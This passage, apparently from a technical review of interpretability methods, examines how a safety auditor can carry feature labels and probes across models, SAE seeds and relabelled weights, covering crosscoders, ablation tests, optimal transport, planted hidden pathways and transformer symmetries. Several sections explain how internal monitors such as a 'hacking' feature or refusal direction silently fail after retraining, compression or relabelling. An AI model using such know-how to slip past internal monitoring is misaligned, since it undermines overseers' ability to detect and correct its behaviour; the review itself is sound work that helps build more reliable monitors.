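A shared label means that, on the training inputs, directions of similar length help to reconstruct both models whenever the latent is active. This is evidence that both models represent something related. It falls short of showing that the feature has kept its meaning, even for two versions of the same model. (Researchers have also extended crosscoders to models with different architectures.)

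The label depends only on the lengths of the two decoder directions, so two equally long directions still give Δ = 0.5 when they are at right angles. The angle is easy to check for a model and its fine-tuned version, because their coordinates should largely agree. A large angle would mean that a probe along the old direction no longer detects the feature.

More seriously, the shared code can hide a change in when the feature is active. Both models get the same strength fⱼ on each input, even if only one of them represents the concept there. Kassem and colleagues compute the code from the average of the two encoders' outputs. Suppose the old model's hacking feature has strength 2 on a phishing request and the new model's has strength 0. If each encoder reads its own model correctly, the latent gets strength 1 and is wrong by 1 in both models. If phishing requests are rare in the training data,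 these errors add almost nothing to the training loss, and the latent stays "shared". Minder and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their crosscoder, which can't distinguish a concept that is new to the chat model from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

Latent scaling can partly avoid this problem. An auditor could apply it to a shared latent, using each model's own decoder direction and only prompts that contain the monitored behaviour. On the phishing request, β would be 2 for the old model and 0 for the new one.

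## The case for judging a match by what the feature does

The methods in the last three sections identify possible matches by comparing weights, activations, directions or contexts. Some researchers accept resemblance as a way to find candidates but argue that only an intervention can confirm a match. The usual intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove a feature's contribution to the activations, run the rest of the model and record how the output changes.

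In the toy network from the first section, ablation can distinguish the original unit 1 from the version with an outgoing weight of 0, although their activations are identical. On the hacking prompt, ablating the original lowers the output by 9, while ablating the other version leaves the output unchanged.

When a match between two models fails such a test, it is hard to tell why. The new model may have lost the feature, the matching may have picked the wrong partner, or the feature may have been an accident of training the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Interventions on single coordinates across model generations face the first two problems at once. The cleanest experiments therefore keep the model fixed and train several SAEs on the same layer, changing only the random seed for their starting weights. Because the model is the same, any failure must come from the features or the matching.

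### How many latents come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order. They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the cosines between encoder directions and once on those between decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

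SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of them. Those trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42%. Adding more seeds slowly increased the fraction of latents with a counterpart in another SAE. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 86.5% accuracy where the latent was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor who had monitored the first latent and then retrained the SAE would have lost it, even though the audited model hadn't changed.

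Paulo and Belrose also weaken the evidence for SAE Match, which pairs latents across the layers of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that the autoencoders SAE Match used all started from the same random seed, so the good matches probably depend on that shared seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. A latent's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original's. The mean was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

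The 30% and the 75% measure different things. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as SAEs get wider, and their Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents. Llama is also a far larger model than GPT-2, and they read the output of an MLP instead of the residual stream. Their criterion is stricter too, since it requires both the encoder and decoder directions to agree. Requiring one-to-one pairs matters little, because both teams got nearly the same matches with and without it. Neither study shows how much of the gap each factor explains.

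Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. With 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, they reached a mean cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched decoder directions, after selecting the training settings that gave the most consistent results. But rare latents matched much less closely. Those active on at most 2.4 tokens per million had a mean of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active group. A latent for an unusual kind of dangerous request could easily be one of the rare ones.

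These studies disagree about which SAEs are most reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of latents were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, compared with 9.8% in TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. However, the L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable, but Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent, partly because their L1 SAEs contained many rarely active latents. An auditor can't yet use these results to choose an SAE type and assume that its latents will reappear when the SAE is retrained.

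Agreement between seeds also needs a baseline, because a large dictionary is likely to contain some fairly close matches by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. In experiments with limited compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different control, training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most latents did not reappear, yet automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a latent is more than an accident of training.

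### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

When a latent from one SAE has no match in another, the second SAE may still capture the information it carried. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No direction in the first has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and a probe that can combine several latents could read the same quantity from either.

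Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The effective rank of the unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions they occupy, was about 59–65% of the layer's width, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. The main directions of one seed's unstable latents also described the unstable latents from other seeds well. In an experiment with artificial data, the researchers placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane and let the other 80 point anywhere in a 32-dimensional space. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while latents for the 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. They caution that this is one way for instability to arise and may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

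Unstable latents also seem to matter less. To compensate for their lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable latents, but this still had a much smaller effect on GPT-2's predictions. Many unstable latents responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable latents. The small average effect is reassuring, but loss over general text can hide the effects of rare latents.

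If the auditor can choose what to monitor, it makes sense to train several SAEs and prefer latents that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the most reproducible latents of many runs. After brief additional training, these reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

However, all these scores compare directions. Two latents with the same decoder direction can be active on different inputs, and neither cosines nor reappearance probabilities measure how removing a latent changes the output.

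### Ablating a latent and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measures that directly. (This is Karl Li, not the Li who led the 2015 work on activation matching.) The experiments use two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds at each chosen layer, sampled 128 latents from each and tested every one against its match in the other four SAEs. That gives 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs for each setting. The test has four steps:

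1. Pair the latents of the two SAEs one to one by the cosine of their decoder directions, using the Hungarian algorithm.
2. Subtract the first latent's contribution from every vector at the layer, run the later layers, and record the change δ in the encoder's output.
3. Starting again from the original activations, do the same with the matched latent from the second SAE. Call this change δ′.
4. Compute the output error, with both sums running over a set of images that neither SAE saw in training:

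ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

ε is 0 if the two ablations have identical effects, 1 if ablating the matched latent has no effect, and 4 if it has exactly the opposite effect. A pair passes when ε is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect, so a match with the right effect at half strength only just passes.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Passes among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
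|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

The last column is more informative for an auditor. Its pairs meet a standard close to the one Paulo and Belrose use for a shared latent, but between 11% and 41% of them failed. No pair with a cosine below that level passed in any of the three settings. Similar directions therefore seem necessary for a similar effect, but they aren't enough.

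The controls suggest that pairs rarely pass by chance. Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed frozen at random values, and none of the 3,200 pairs with these SAEs passed in any setting. No pair passed when Li instead kept the trained SAEs and shuffled the matches among the sampled latents. Li chose the bound of 0.25 before measuring these settings. Tightening it to 0.1 lowers the pass rate at DINOv2's layer 6 to 7.5%, and loosening it to 0.5 raises it to 16.3%, so most of the pairs that fail there are not close to passing.

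Advocates of optimal transport would suspect that many failures come from split features. Li tested this by replacing the match with a combination of latents. A sum of up to eight greedily chosen latents raised the number of passes in the last setting from 1,790 to 1,795, and a weighted sum of all the latents raised it to 1,852. Most latents that lacked a good single match also lacked a good combined one, so splitting explains few of the failures in these SAEs.

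### What two latents must share

Running the later layers for every ablation takes time, so Li also looks for a cheaper test at the layer itself. Suppose the first latent has strength z on a given patch and adds the vector z d, where d is its decoder direction. Its match has strength z′ and adds z′ d′. Both directions have length 1, and their cosine is c. The squared difference between the two contributions is

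‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z′² + z² − 2c z z′.

The layer error adds this up over all patches and divides by Σ z², the squared size of the first latent's contributions:

Layer error = 1 + Σ z′² / Σ z² − 2c Σ z z′ / Σ z²

Two more quantities simplify it. Let r = √(Σ z′² / Σ z²) be the size of the second latent's strengths relative to the first's, and let ρ = Σ z z′ / √(Σ z² Σ z′²) be the cosine between the two lists of strengths, which Li calls the code cosine. It is 1 if the latents rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they are never active on the same patch. Then Σ z z′ / Σ z² = rρ, and

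Layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Suppose two latents have equal overall strength (r = 1) and almost identical directions (c = 0.98). If their code cosine is 0.95, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.14, and the pair passes at the same bound of 0.25. If the code cosine is 0.5, the layer error is 1.02, slightly worse than the error of 1 from a match that adds nothing, and the pair fails. Both pairs would get the same score if we compared only their decoder directions.

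The formula also shows how lenient the usual threshold is. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², reached when r = cρ, so passing requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would have an error of at least 0.51 even if they were active on exactly the same patches.

This layer test mispredicted the result of the full ablation test for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for Li's best rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. Li added the layer test after seeing the main results, but it was also more accurate on new images and on a second sample of latents. At DINOv2's layer 6, the layer test took 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers.

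The layer test is still only a preliminary check. One pair of latents kept a layer error below the bound on several independent sets of images, but on the last set its output error was 0.451, compared with a layer error of 0.178. The two latents added similar vectors at the layer, and later layers amplified the difference between them. An auditor who relied on the layer test would have wrongly accepted this match, which is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a good one.

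Li's results come from vision encoders, which output a set of vectors instead of a decision or a sentence, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models. The test also doesn't settle what a latent means. Li tried to use the outlines of labelled objects in the images to check whether latents that passed also kept their names, but more than nine in ten latents didn't correspond to any labelled object.

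The ablation test would extend easily to two language models with the same vocabulary, because an auditor can compare changes in their output probabilities. The layer test would be harder to extend because it requires both contributions to be in the same coordinates.

### Carrying an attribution graph between seeds

An attribution graph estimates how much each latent at one layer affects each latent at a later one. Researchers use these graphs to trace how a model reaches an answer, so an auditor might want to know whether a monitored latent still has the same causes and effects. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tests how much of a graph stays the same on Pythia-70M when the seed changes.

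The graph between neighbouring layers is a table W = EJD. D holds the decoder directions at the first layer, J describes how the model passes small changes on to the next layer, and E holds the encoder directions there. Suppose each decoder direction of SAE A is a combination of decoder directions of SAE B, so that D_A = D_B M, and likewise E_A = N E_B for the encoders. Then

W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M.

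One SAE's graph can therefore be calculated exactly from the other's without pairing any latents. In practice the combinations are only approximate. Li let each combination use a few directions with positive weights, then measured the share of the graph's squared size that the result reconstructed. Across seeds, this share was 0.57 for the combinations and 0.22 for one-to-one matching. Only 20% of decoder directions needed just one partner.

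Matching one latent to several therefore helped much more here than in the ablation test. The two results are compatible because the graph score counts partial success, while an ablation passes only if its effect is close to the original. The graph calculation also uses only directions, while an ablation's effect depends on which latents are active.

That dependence also weakened the match between graphs. When Li compared only the latents active in SAE A, the full graph of SAE B reconstructed 0.85 of the original. When SAE B also kept only its own active latents, the score fell to 0.47. These are TopK SAEs, which set every latent outside the top k to zero, and much of the missing information was in latents that had narrowly missed the cutoff. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. If a monitored latent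 seems to have disappeared after retraining, an auditor should therefore check its value before the cutoff is applied.

A more accurate account of the latents may still predict the model's behaviour less well. Li's improved graph predicts which latents will switch on or off after an ablation, and it reduced the typical error in their predicted strengths from 0.74 to 0.12. But when Li used those strengths to predict how the ablation would change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, the average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Measuring the output directly is safer for questions about behaviour.

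### Transport between effects

Ablation is normally used to check a match from another method, but we can also use it to find matches by describing each unit by the changes that ablating it causes. In the toy network, ablating unit 1 changes the output by −9 on the hacking prompt and 0 on the recipe, while ablating unit 2 changes it by −10 and −30. After the swap, the unit with effects (−9, 0) is unit 2. Matching units by their effects recovers the swap without comparing any weights or activations.

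Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, combine this idea with optimal transport. They start from a hypothesis about how a network solves a task, written as a small program with named variables. In binary addition, for example, the variables include the digits carried from one column to the next. PLOT then looks for the parts of the network that play each variable's role:

1. Take pairs of inputs. For each variable in the program, replace its value on the first input with its value on the second, and record how the program's answer changes.
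2. Do the same for each candidate part of the network, such as a unit, a group of directions or a whole layer.
3. Collect these changes into an "effect signature" for every variable and every part. Use the Sinkhorn algorithm to match the two sets of signatures, with squared distance as the cost.
4. Choose how many parts to use for each variable, and how strongly to change them, on a second set of input pairs. Measure the result on a third.

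The score is the share of test pairs for which the changed network gives the answer the program predicts. Chang and colleagues compared PLOT with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation of a layer's activations until swapping some of the rotated coordinates has the predicted effect. They also combined the two methods, using PLOT to choose the layer or time step and DAS to find the directions within it.

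| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two pairs of objects | 0.993 in 4 seconds | – | 0.997 in 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | 0.936 in 20 seconds | 0.991 in 15 seconds | 0.991 in 55 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions (Gemma-2-2B) | 0.861 in 68 minutes | 0.875 in 25 minutes | 0.896 in 510 minutes |

PLOT loses little accuracy and saves a lot of time, especially when used to guide DAS. It compares two systems through their outputs, so they don't need to have the same width or coordinates. This would suit an auditor comparing two different models, although Chang and colleagues matched a network to a program and didn't try matching two networks. They point out that a high score supports a match only on the input pairs tested. Two parts of a network can also change the answer in the same way for different reasons, and their signatures would not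 show the difference.

### What interventions can miss

Computation time is the smallest difficulty. At 1.08 seconds per pair, testing all 6,144 matches between two of Li's SAEs would take almost two hours, and it would take far longer for large language models. But a safety auditor usually monitors only a short list of features, and can screen the rest with a faster test.

The choice of inputs is harder to get right. Ablating a hacking latent on prompts about cooking changes nothing in either model, so the test can't show whether the match is right. Li, like Cao and colleagues, excluded latents that were rarely active. The auditor therefore needs prompts that activate the feature, including kinds that the original monitor's developers may not have considered.

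Interventions can also put a model into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a layer of two units whose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They found such states with three common techniques, including DAS and SAE reconstruction. Some are harmless because the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, so an intervention can give the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

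Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. When they trained DAS on the altered models to change a pronoun from "he" to "she" or the reverse, it usually found the planted pathways. For the kinds of pathway that push individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect through the planted pathway.

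On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far altered activations are from natural ones were worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen's test did better. It forces later units back into the range they have on ordinary inputs and measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well when the pathway pushed individual units outside that range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

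It is less clear how often unmodified models have this problem. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one version of DAS on verb agreement, after Liu and Chen had barred it from the directions that carried the real signal. Methods that search for an effective intervention seem most prone to this problem, because they will use any pathway that works. Ablating a single feature involves no such search, but it can still produce unnatural activations, and later layers may partly compensate for what it removes. If two features have the same effect, an auditor can repeat both ablations with later units held to their normal range. The match is less trustworthy if the effects then differ.

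## Which relabellings leave a transformer unchanged

A matching method can only find relabellings in the set it searches. Most of the methods above search reorderings, which are too small a set even for the toy network from the first section. If we multiply unit 1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the output stays the same for every input. But the alarm at 2.5, which used to need at least three more hacking terms than cookery terms, now goes off with one more. Matching by correlation would miss this problem because correlation ignores scale.

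Transformers allow more changes of this kind, and different ones in different places.

### Units, heads, coordinates and latents

Reordering the hidden units of an MLP leaves its output unchanged, as in the toy network. Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, u and σ(g), computed from the same input with separate weights. Sweeney shows that reversing the signs of both the weights that compute u and the unit's outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. So does multiplying the weights that compute u by a nonzero constant and dividing the outgoing weights by it. Which of a gated neuron's two "poles", in Cammarata's terms, counts as positive is therefore a convention.

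Attention heads allow more than permutations. A head turns each token's vector x into a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value the head copies to the first, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the copied values into the residual stream. For tokens x and y, the dot product is x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ, which depends on the weights only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. We can therefore replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix M, because M and M⁻¹ cancel. The same holds for W_V and W_O, since the head's output depends only on their product. We can also reorder the heads, because the layer adds their outputs.

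Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which restricts this freedom by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that the queries and keys can then be changed only by rotating and rescaling each pair separately if the attention layer is to stay the same. The values keep their full freedom. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives formulas for the remaining freedom. In a basic layer with 32 heads of 128 coordinates each, the queries and keys leave 32 × 128² = 524,288 numbers undetermined. With rotary encoding and eight groups of heads that share keys, they leave 8 × 128 = 1,024.

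Coordinate 5 of a head's value vector therefore has no meaning by itself, because a mixture of coordinates could replace it without changing the output. The products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O don't depend on the choice of coordinates. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses such quantities to characterise heads, and an auditor comparing heads should too.

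| Numbered parts | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Hidden units, plain MLP | Reordering; with ReLU, also positive rescaling |
| Hidden units, gated MLP | Reordering, sign flips and rescaling |
| Attention heads | Reordering |
| Value coordinates inside a head | Any invertible mixture |
| Query and key coordinates inside a head | Any invertible mixture; with rotary encoding, only rotation and rescaling within pairs |
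| Residual coordinates with LayerNorm | Reordering, and reversing all signs at once |
| Residual coordinates with RMSNorm | Reordering and independent sign flips |
| SAE latents | Reordering |

These relabellings are mostly independent of one another. Relabelling the residual stream doesn't change the activations of MLP units, because the weights that read from the stream undo the change. It would therefore break a probe on the residual stream but not a monitor on an MLP neuron. An SAE's latents also keep their activations if the same relabelling is applied to its encoder and decoder.

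### Why one flipped sign matters to LayerNorm

The two residual-stream rows of the table differ because of normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a layer. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate. Both then multiply each coordinate by its own learned constant, called a gain.

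For a relabelling to work, flipping a sign before normalisation must flip the same sign after it and change nothing else. With all gains equal to 1, the vector (3, 4) gives:

| Input | After RMSNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | (−1, 1) |
| (−3, 4), first sign flipped | (−0.85, 1.13) | (−1, 1) |
| (−3, −4), both signs flipped | (−0.85, −1.13) | (1, −1) |

Flipping one or both signs of a two-entry vector before RMSNorm gives the same result as flipping them afterwards, because RMSNorm divides by a quantity computed from squares, which don't depend on sign. LayerNorm fails this test when only one sign changes. If the entries are 3 and 4 and the 3 becomes −3, LayerNorm would have to return (1, 1) to pass. But the flip also moves the average from 3.5 to 0.5, and the output is the same as before the flip. Flipping both signs also flips the sign of the average, so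 LayerNorm passes in that case.

Sweeney proved this for whole transformers and checked it on seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Random permitted relabellings changed the models' output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which LayerNorm doesn't permit, changed a score by as much as 105.8.

For an RMSNorm model with 4,096 residual coordinates, a search over reorderings alone considers one of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible patterns of signs.

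### Matching on absolute correlation

A coordinate that has changed sign has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, so ordinary activation matching avoids the correct pair. Suppose a model has four uncorrelated coordinates, and the last two have changed sign in a copy. The true pairing has a total correlation of 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Swapping the partners of the last two raises the total to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so the algorithm chooses the swap and gets half the coordinates wrong, however much data it has.

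Sweeney fixes this by finding the pairing with the highest total absolute correlation, then taking each sign from the matched correlation. In the example, this gives the true pairing a score of 4. Sweeney also proves that when the coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two have flipped sign, ordinary matching correctly pairs only those that kept their sign, which is about half of them if the signs are random.

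Real coordinates are somewhat correlated, but the prediction was still close. Sweeney randomly relabelled the coordinates of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tried to recover the relabelling from activations. Ordinary correlation recovered 49.4–49.9% of the coordinates, and absolute correlation recovered 100%. On the smaller TinyLlama, 22 tokens were enough to recover the relabelling perfectly.

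Absolute correlation also makes chance matches easier, because a strong negative correlation counts as a good match. In one control, Sweeney shuffled the tokens so that the two sets of activations no longer came from the same text. The algorithm still returned a complete pairing, and 49.7% of its signs were negative. Many negative signs in a pairing are therefore not evidence that coordinates flipped.

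### Tests with a known relabelling

To measure what ignoring the signs costs, Sweeney moved a trained adapter between two copies of one model. An adapter is a small set of weight changes that gives a model a skill, in this case telling positive from negative film reviews. Sweeney trained it on the original model, relabelled a copy of that model at random, and transferred the adapter in three ways:

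| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled copy without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter reordered, signs included | 0.944 | 0.950 |

Qwen's accuracy differed from the original by one review out of 872 with the signs included. The adapter was useless on Qwen without them, even though every coordinate went to the correct position.

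The same can happen to a probe. Let wⱼ be its coefficients in the correct new order, and let sⱼ be 1 or −1 depending on whether coordinate j flipped. The cosine between the probe with its signs ignored and the correct probe is

Σ sⱼwⱼ² / Σ wⱼ².

If the flipped coordinates carry half of the probe's squared weight, the cosine between the reordered probe and the direction it should read is 0.

Correcting the order but not the signs can be worse than correcting neither. Sweeney relabelled a copy of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned it for 50 steps and averaged its weights with the original's. The loss barrier was 6.14 without matching, 7.69 with the correct order but no signs, and 0.00 with both. Correcting only the order averages many weights with their negatives, which cancels them.

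Sweeney used known relabellings to audit published methods that report coordinates by number. One finds a direction in Llama 2's chat model that controls refusal. In a replication, removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 20 out of 20 to 3. The audit has four steps:

1. Relabel the model with an exact symmetry.
2. Check that its outputs haven't changed.
3. Run the method again and compare the coordinates it lists with the original list.
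4. Translate the new list back through the known relabelling and compare again.

For the refusal direction, the two lists of the ten largest coordinates had none in common until Sweeney translated the coordinates back, after which all ten matched. Attribution scores, which estimate how much each coordinate contributes to an output, gave the same result in four language models. Zero overlap is expected by chance, since two random sets of ten from 4,096 coordinates share 0.02 coordinates on average. A report that "coordinate 1,204 controls refusal" therefore needs to identify the exact checkpoint.

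These tests establish that a transfer procedure must handle signs. Because Sweeney created the correct match in each test by relabelling one model, they can't show that two separately trained models have corresponding coordinates at all. On unaltered checkpoints, Sweeney found that models trained from the same base mostly kept their coordinates in place, while models from separate training runs shared only a few reliably matched pairs of coordinates.

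Developers do relabel models in ordinary work, though. Kim (2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*) notes that some compression tools move scale from one layer to the next, or rotate the internal representation before deleting parts of it. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the freedom in attention values to make models easier to store at lower precision. A probe trained before compression may therefore fail afterwards, even if the model's behaviour has barely changed.

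Kim also found that relabelling can mislead auditors who choose which heads to examine by gradient size, a measure of how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant changes the gradients of both but not the model's predictions. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, the two rankings disagreed about 4 of the 22 heads to remove, and the pruned models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. Ranking heads by how much ablating them changes the output avoids the problem, because that change doesn't depend on the scaling.

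### When full rotations are allowed

Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the division in RMSNorm would allow any rotation of the residual stream, but the gains, which scale each coordinate separately, prevent this. Suppose two coordinates have gains of 1 and 2. If we swap the coordinates, we can swap the gains too. But after a 45° rotation, each new coordinate contains both old ones, and a single gain can't multiply one part by 1 and the other by 2. Only coordinates with equal gains in every layer could be mixed freely, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

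But a developer can multiply each gain into the weights that read its coordinate, which has the same effect and sets every remaining gain to 1. Any rotation of the residual stream then leaves the model's output unchanged, as long as all the weights that read from or write to the stream rotate too. The same is true of LayerNorm models once someone moves the subtraction of the mean into the neighbouring weights.

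Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched this larger set. They fitted one rotation for the residual stream and paired up the MLP units and attention heads. Starting from a match based on weights alone, their "learned matching" then adjusted the rotation and pairings to lower the loss of mixtures of the two models. They tested it on independently trained vision transformers and small GPT-2 models, and measured the loss barrier:

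| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Some of the barrier that remains after reordering therefore comes from searching too small a set of transformations. Learned matching barely changed the pairings of MLP units and heads that weight matching had found, so most of its improvement came from the rotation. However, learned matching trains directly on the loss of the averaged model. A low barrier is also weak evidence about individual units, and the models were small, with six layers and at most 512 residual coordinates.

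Tran and colleagues reset all the attention and MLP layers of a model, retrained them from different random weights, and aligned the results. The barrier disappeared on small datasets but remained on ImageNet and three large text collections, even though they tried many orders of the heads. They acknowledge that a better alignment could exist, because nobody has worked out all the symmetries of a deep transformer.

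In an experiment that reset only the first attention layer, pairing the heads without aligning the coordinates inside them left roughly 60–90% of the loss barrier, while aligning those coordinates as well left 7–12%.

Theus and colleagues also describe an exact symmetry that allows one unit to match several. A ReLU unit can split into two without changing the output, because ReLU(z) = ReLU(0.4z) + ReLU(0.6z). Attention heads can split in a similar way. This makes the case for matching ReLU units and attention heads with optimal transport stronger, at least when one model is wider than the other. GELU, the smooth alternative to ReLU in GPT-2, doesn't allow such a split.

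A larger search set may include changes that alter the model, so it isn't always better. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, show this happening when a method treats all the heads in a layer as one long list of units. Reordering that list can put units from different heads into the same head, which they call head contamination, and the model then no longer computes the same function. Their method, TransFusion, uses reorderings but no rotations. It first pairs whole heads, then reorders units only within each pair.

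They used it to move fine-tuning from one version of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to a version trained on different data. The figures are changes in the new version's accuracy, in percentage points, on satellite photographs (EuroSAT) and house numbers (SVHN):

| Method | EuroSAT | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | −7.62 | −22.00 |
| Optimal transport | −14.05 | −12.30 |
| Git Re-Basin | +0.95 | +0.79 |
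| TransFusion | +4.95 | +3.64 |

TransFusion did best, but the new version reached only about 54% on EuroSAT and 50% on SVHN, while the original fine-tuned models scored above 95%, so most of the skill failed to transfer. The way TransFusion pairs heads may be partly responsible. It compares the singular values of their query, key and value weights, which describe how strongly a head responds but not what it responds to. Doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights would also change these values without changing what the head does. Theus and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O.

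Whether an auditor should allow rotations depends on what the monitor reads. A rotation, like any Procrustes map, can carry over a probe or an SAE direction, but usually not a label on a single coordinate. Sweeney proves that a rotation or reflection sends every coordinate to a single coordinate only if it is a reordering, possibly with sign flips.

### Why function alone cannot fix the match

Suppose an auditor wants a procedure that takes two models and returns the relabelling that carries labels from the first to the second. Two requirements seem reasonable:

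- The answer depends only on what the models compute. Replacing the second model with a relabelled copy of itself makes no difference.
- The answer keeps track of the units. If someone swaps two units in the second model, the labels follow them.

Sweeney proves that no procedure can meet both. In the toy network, the "hacking" label belongs on unit 1 of the original and on unit 2 of the swapped copy. The two networks give identical outputs, so a procedure that uses only outputs must return the same answer for both and will be wrong for at least one of them. An auditor who can query a model but can't see inside it therefore cannot transfer a label to a particular unit, however many queries the developer allows.

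The missing information can come from inside the models, through weights, activations or ablations, although the auditor still has to test the resulting match.

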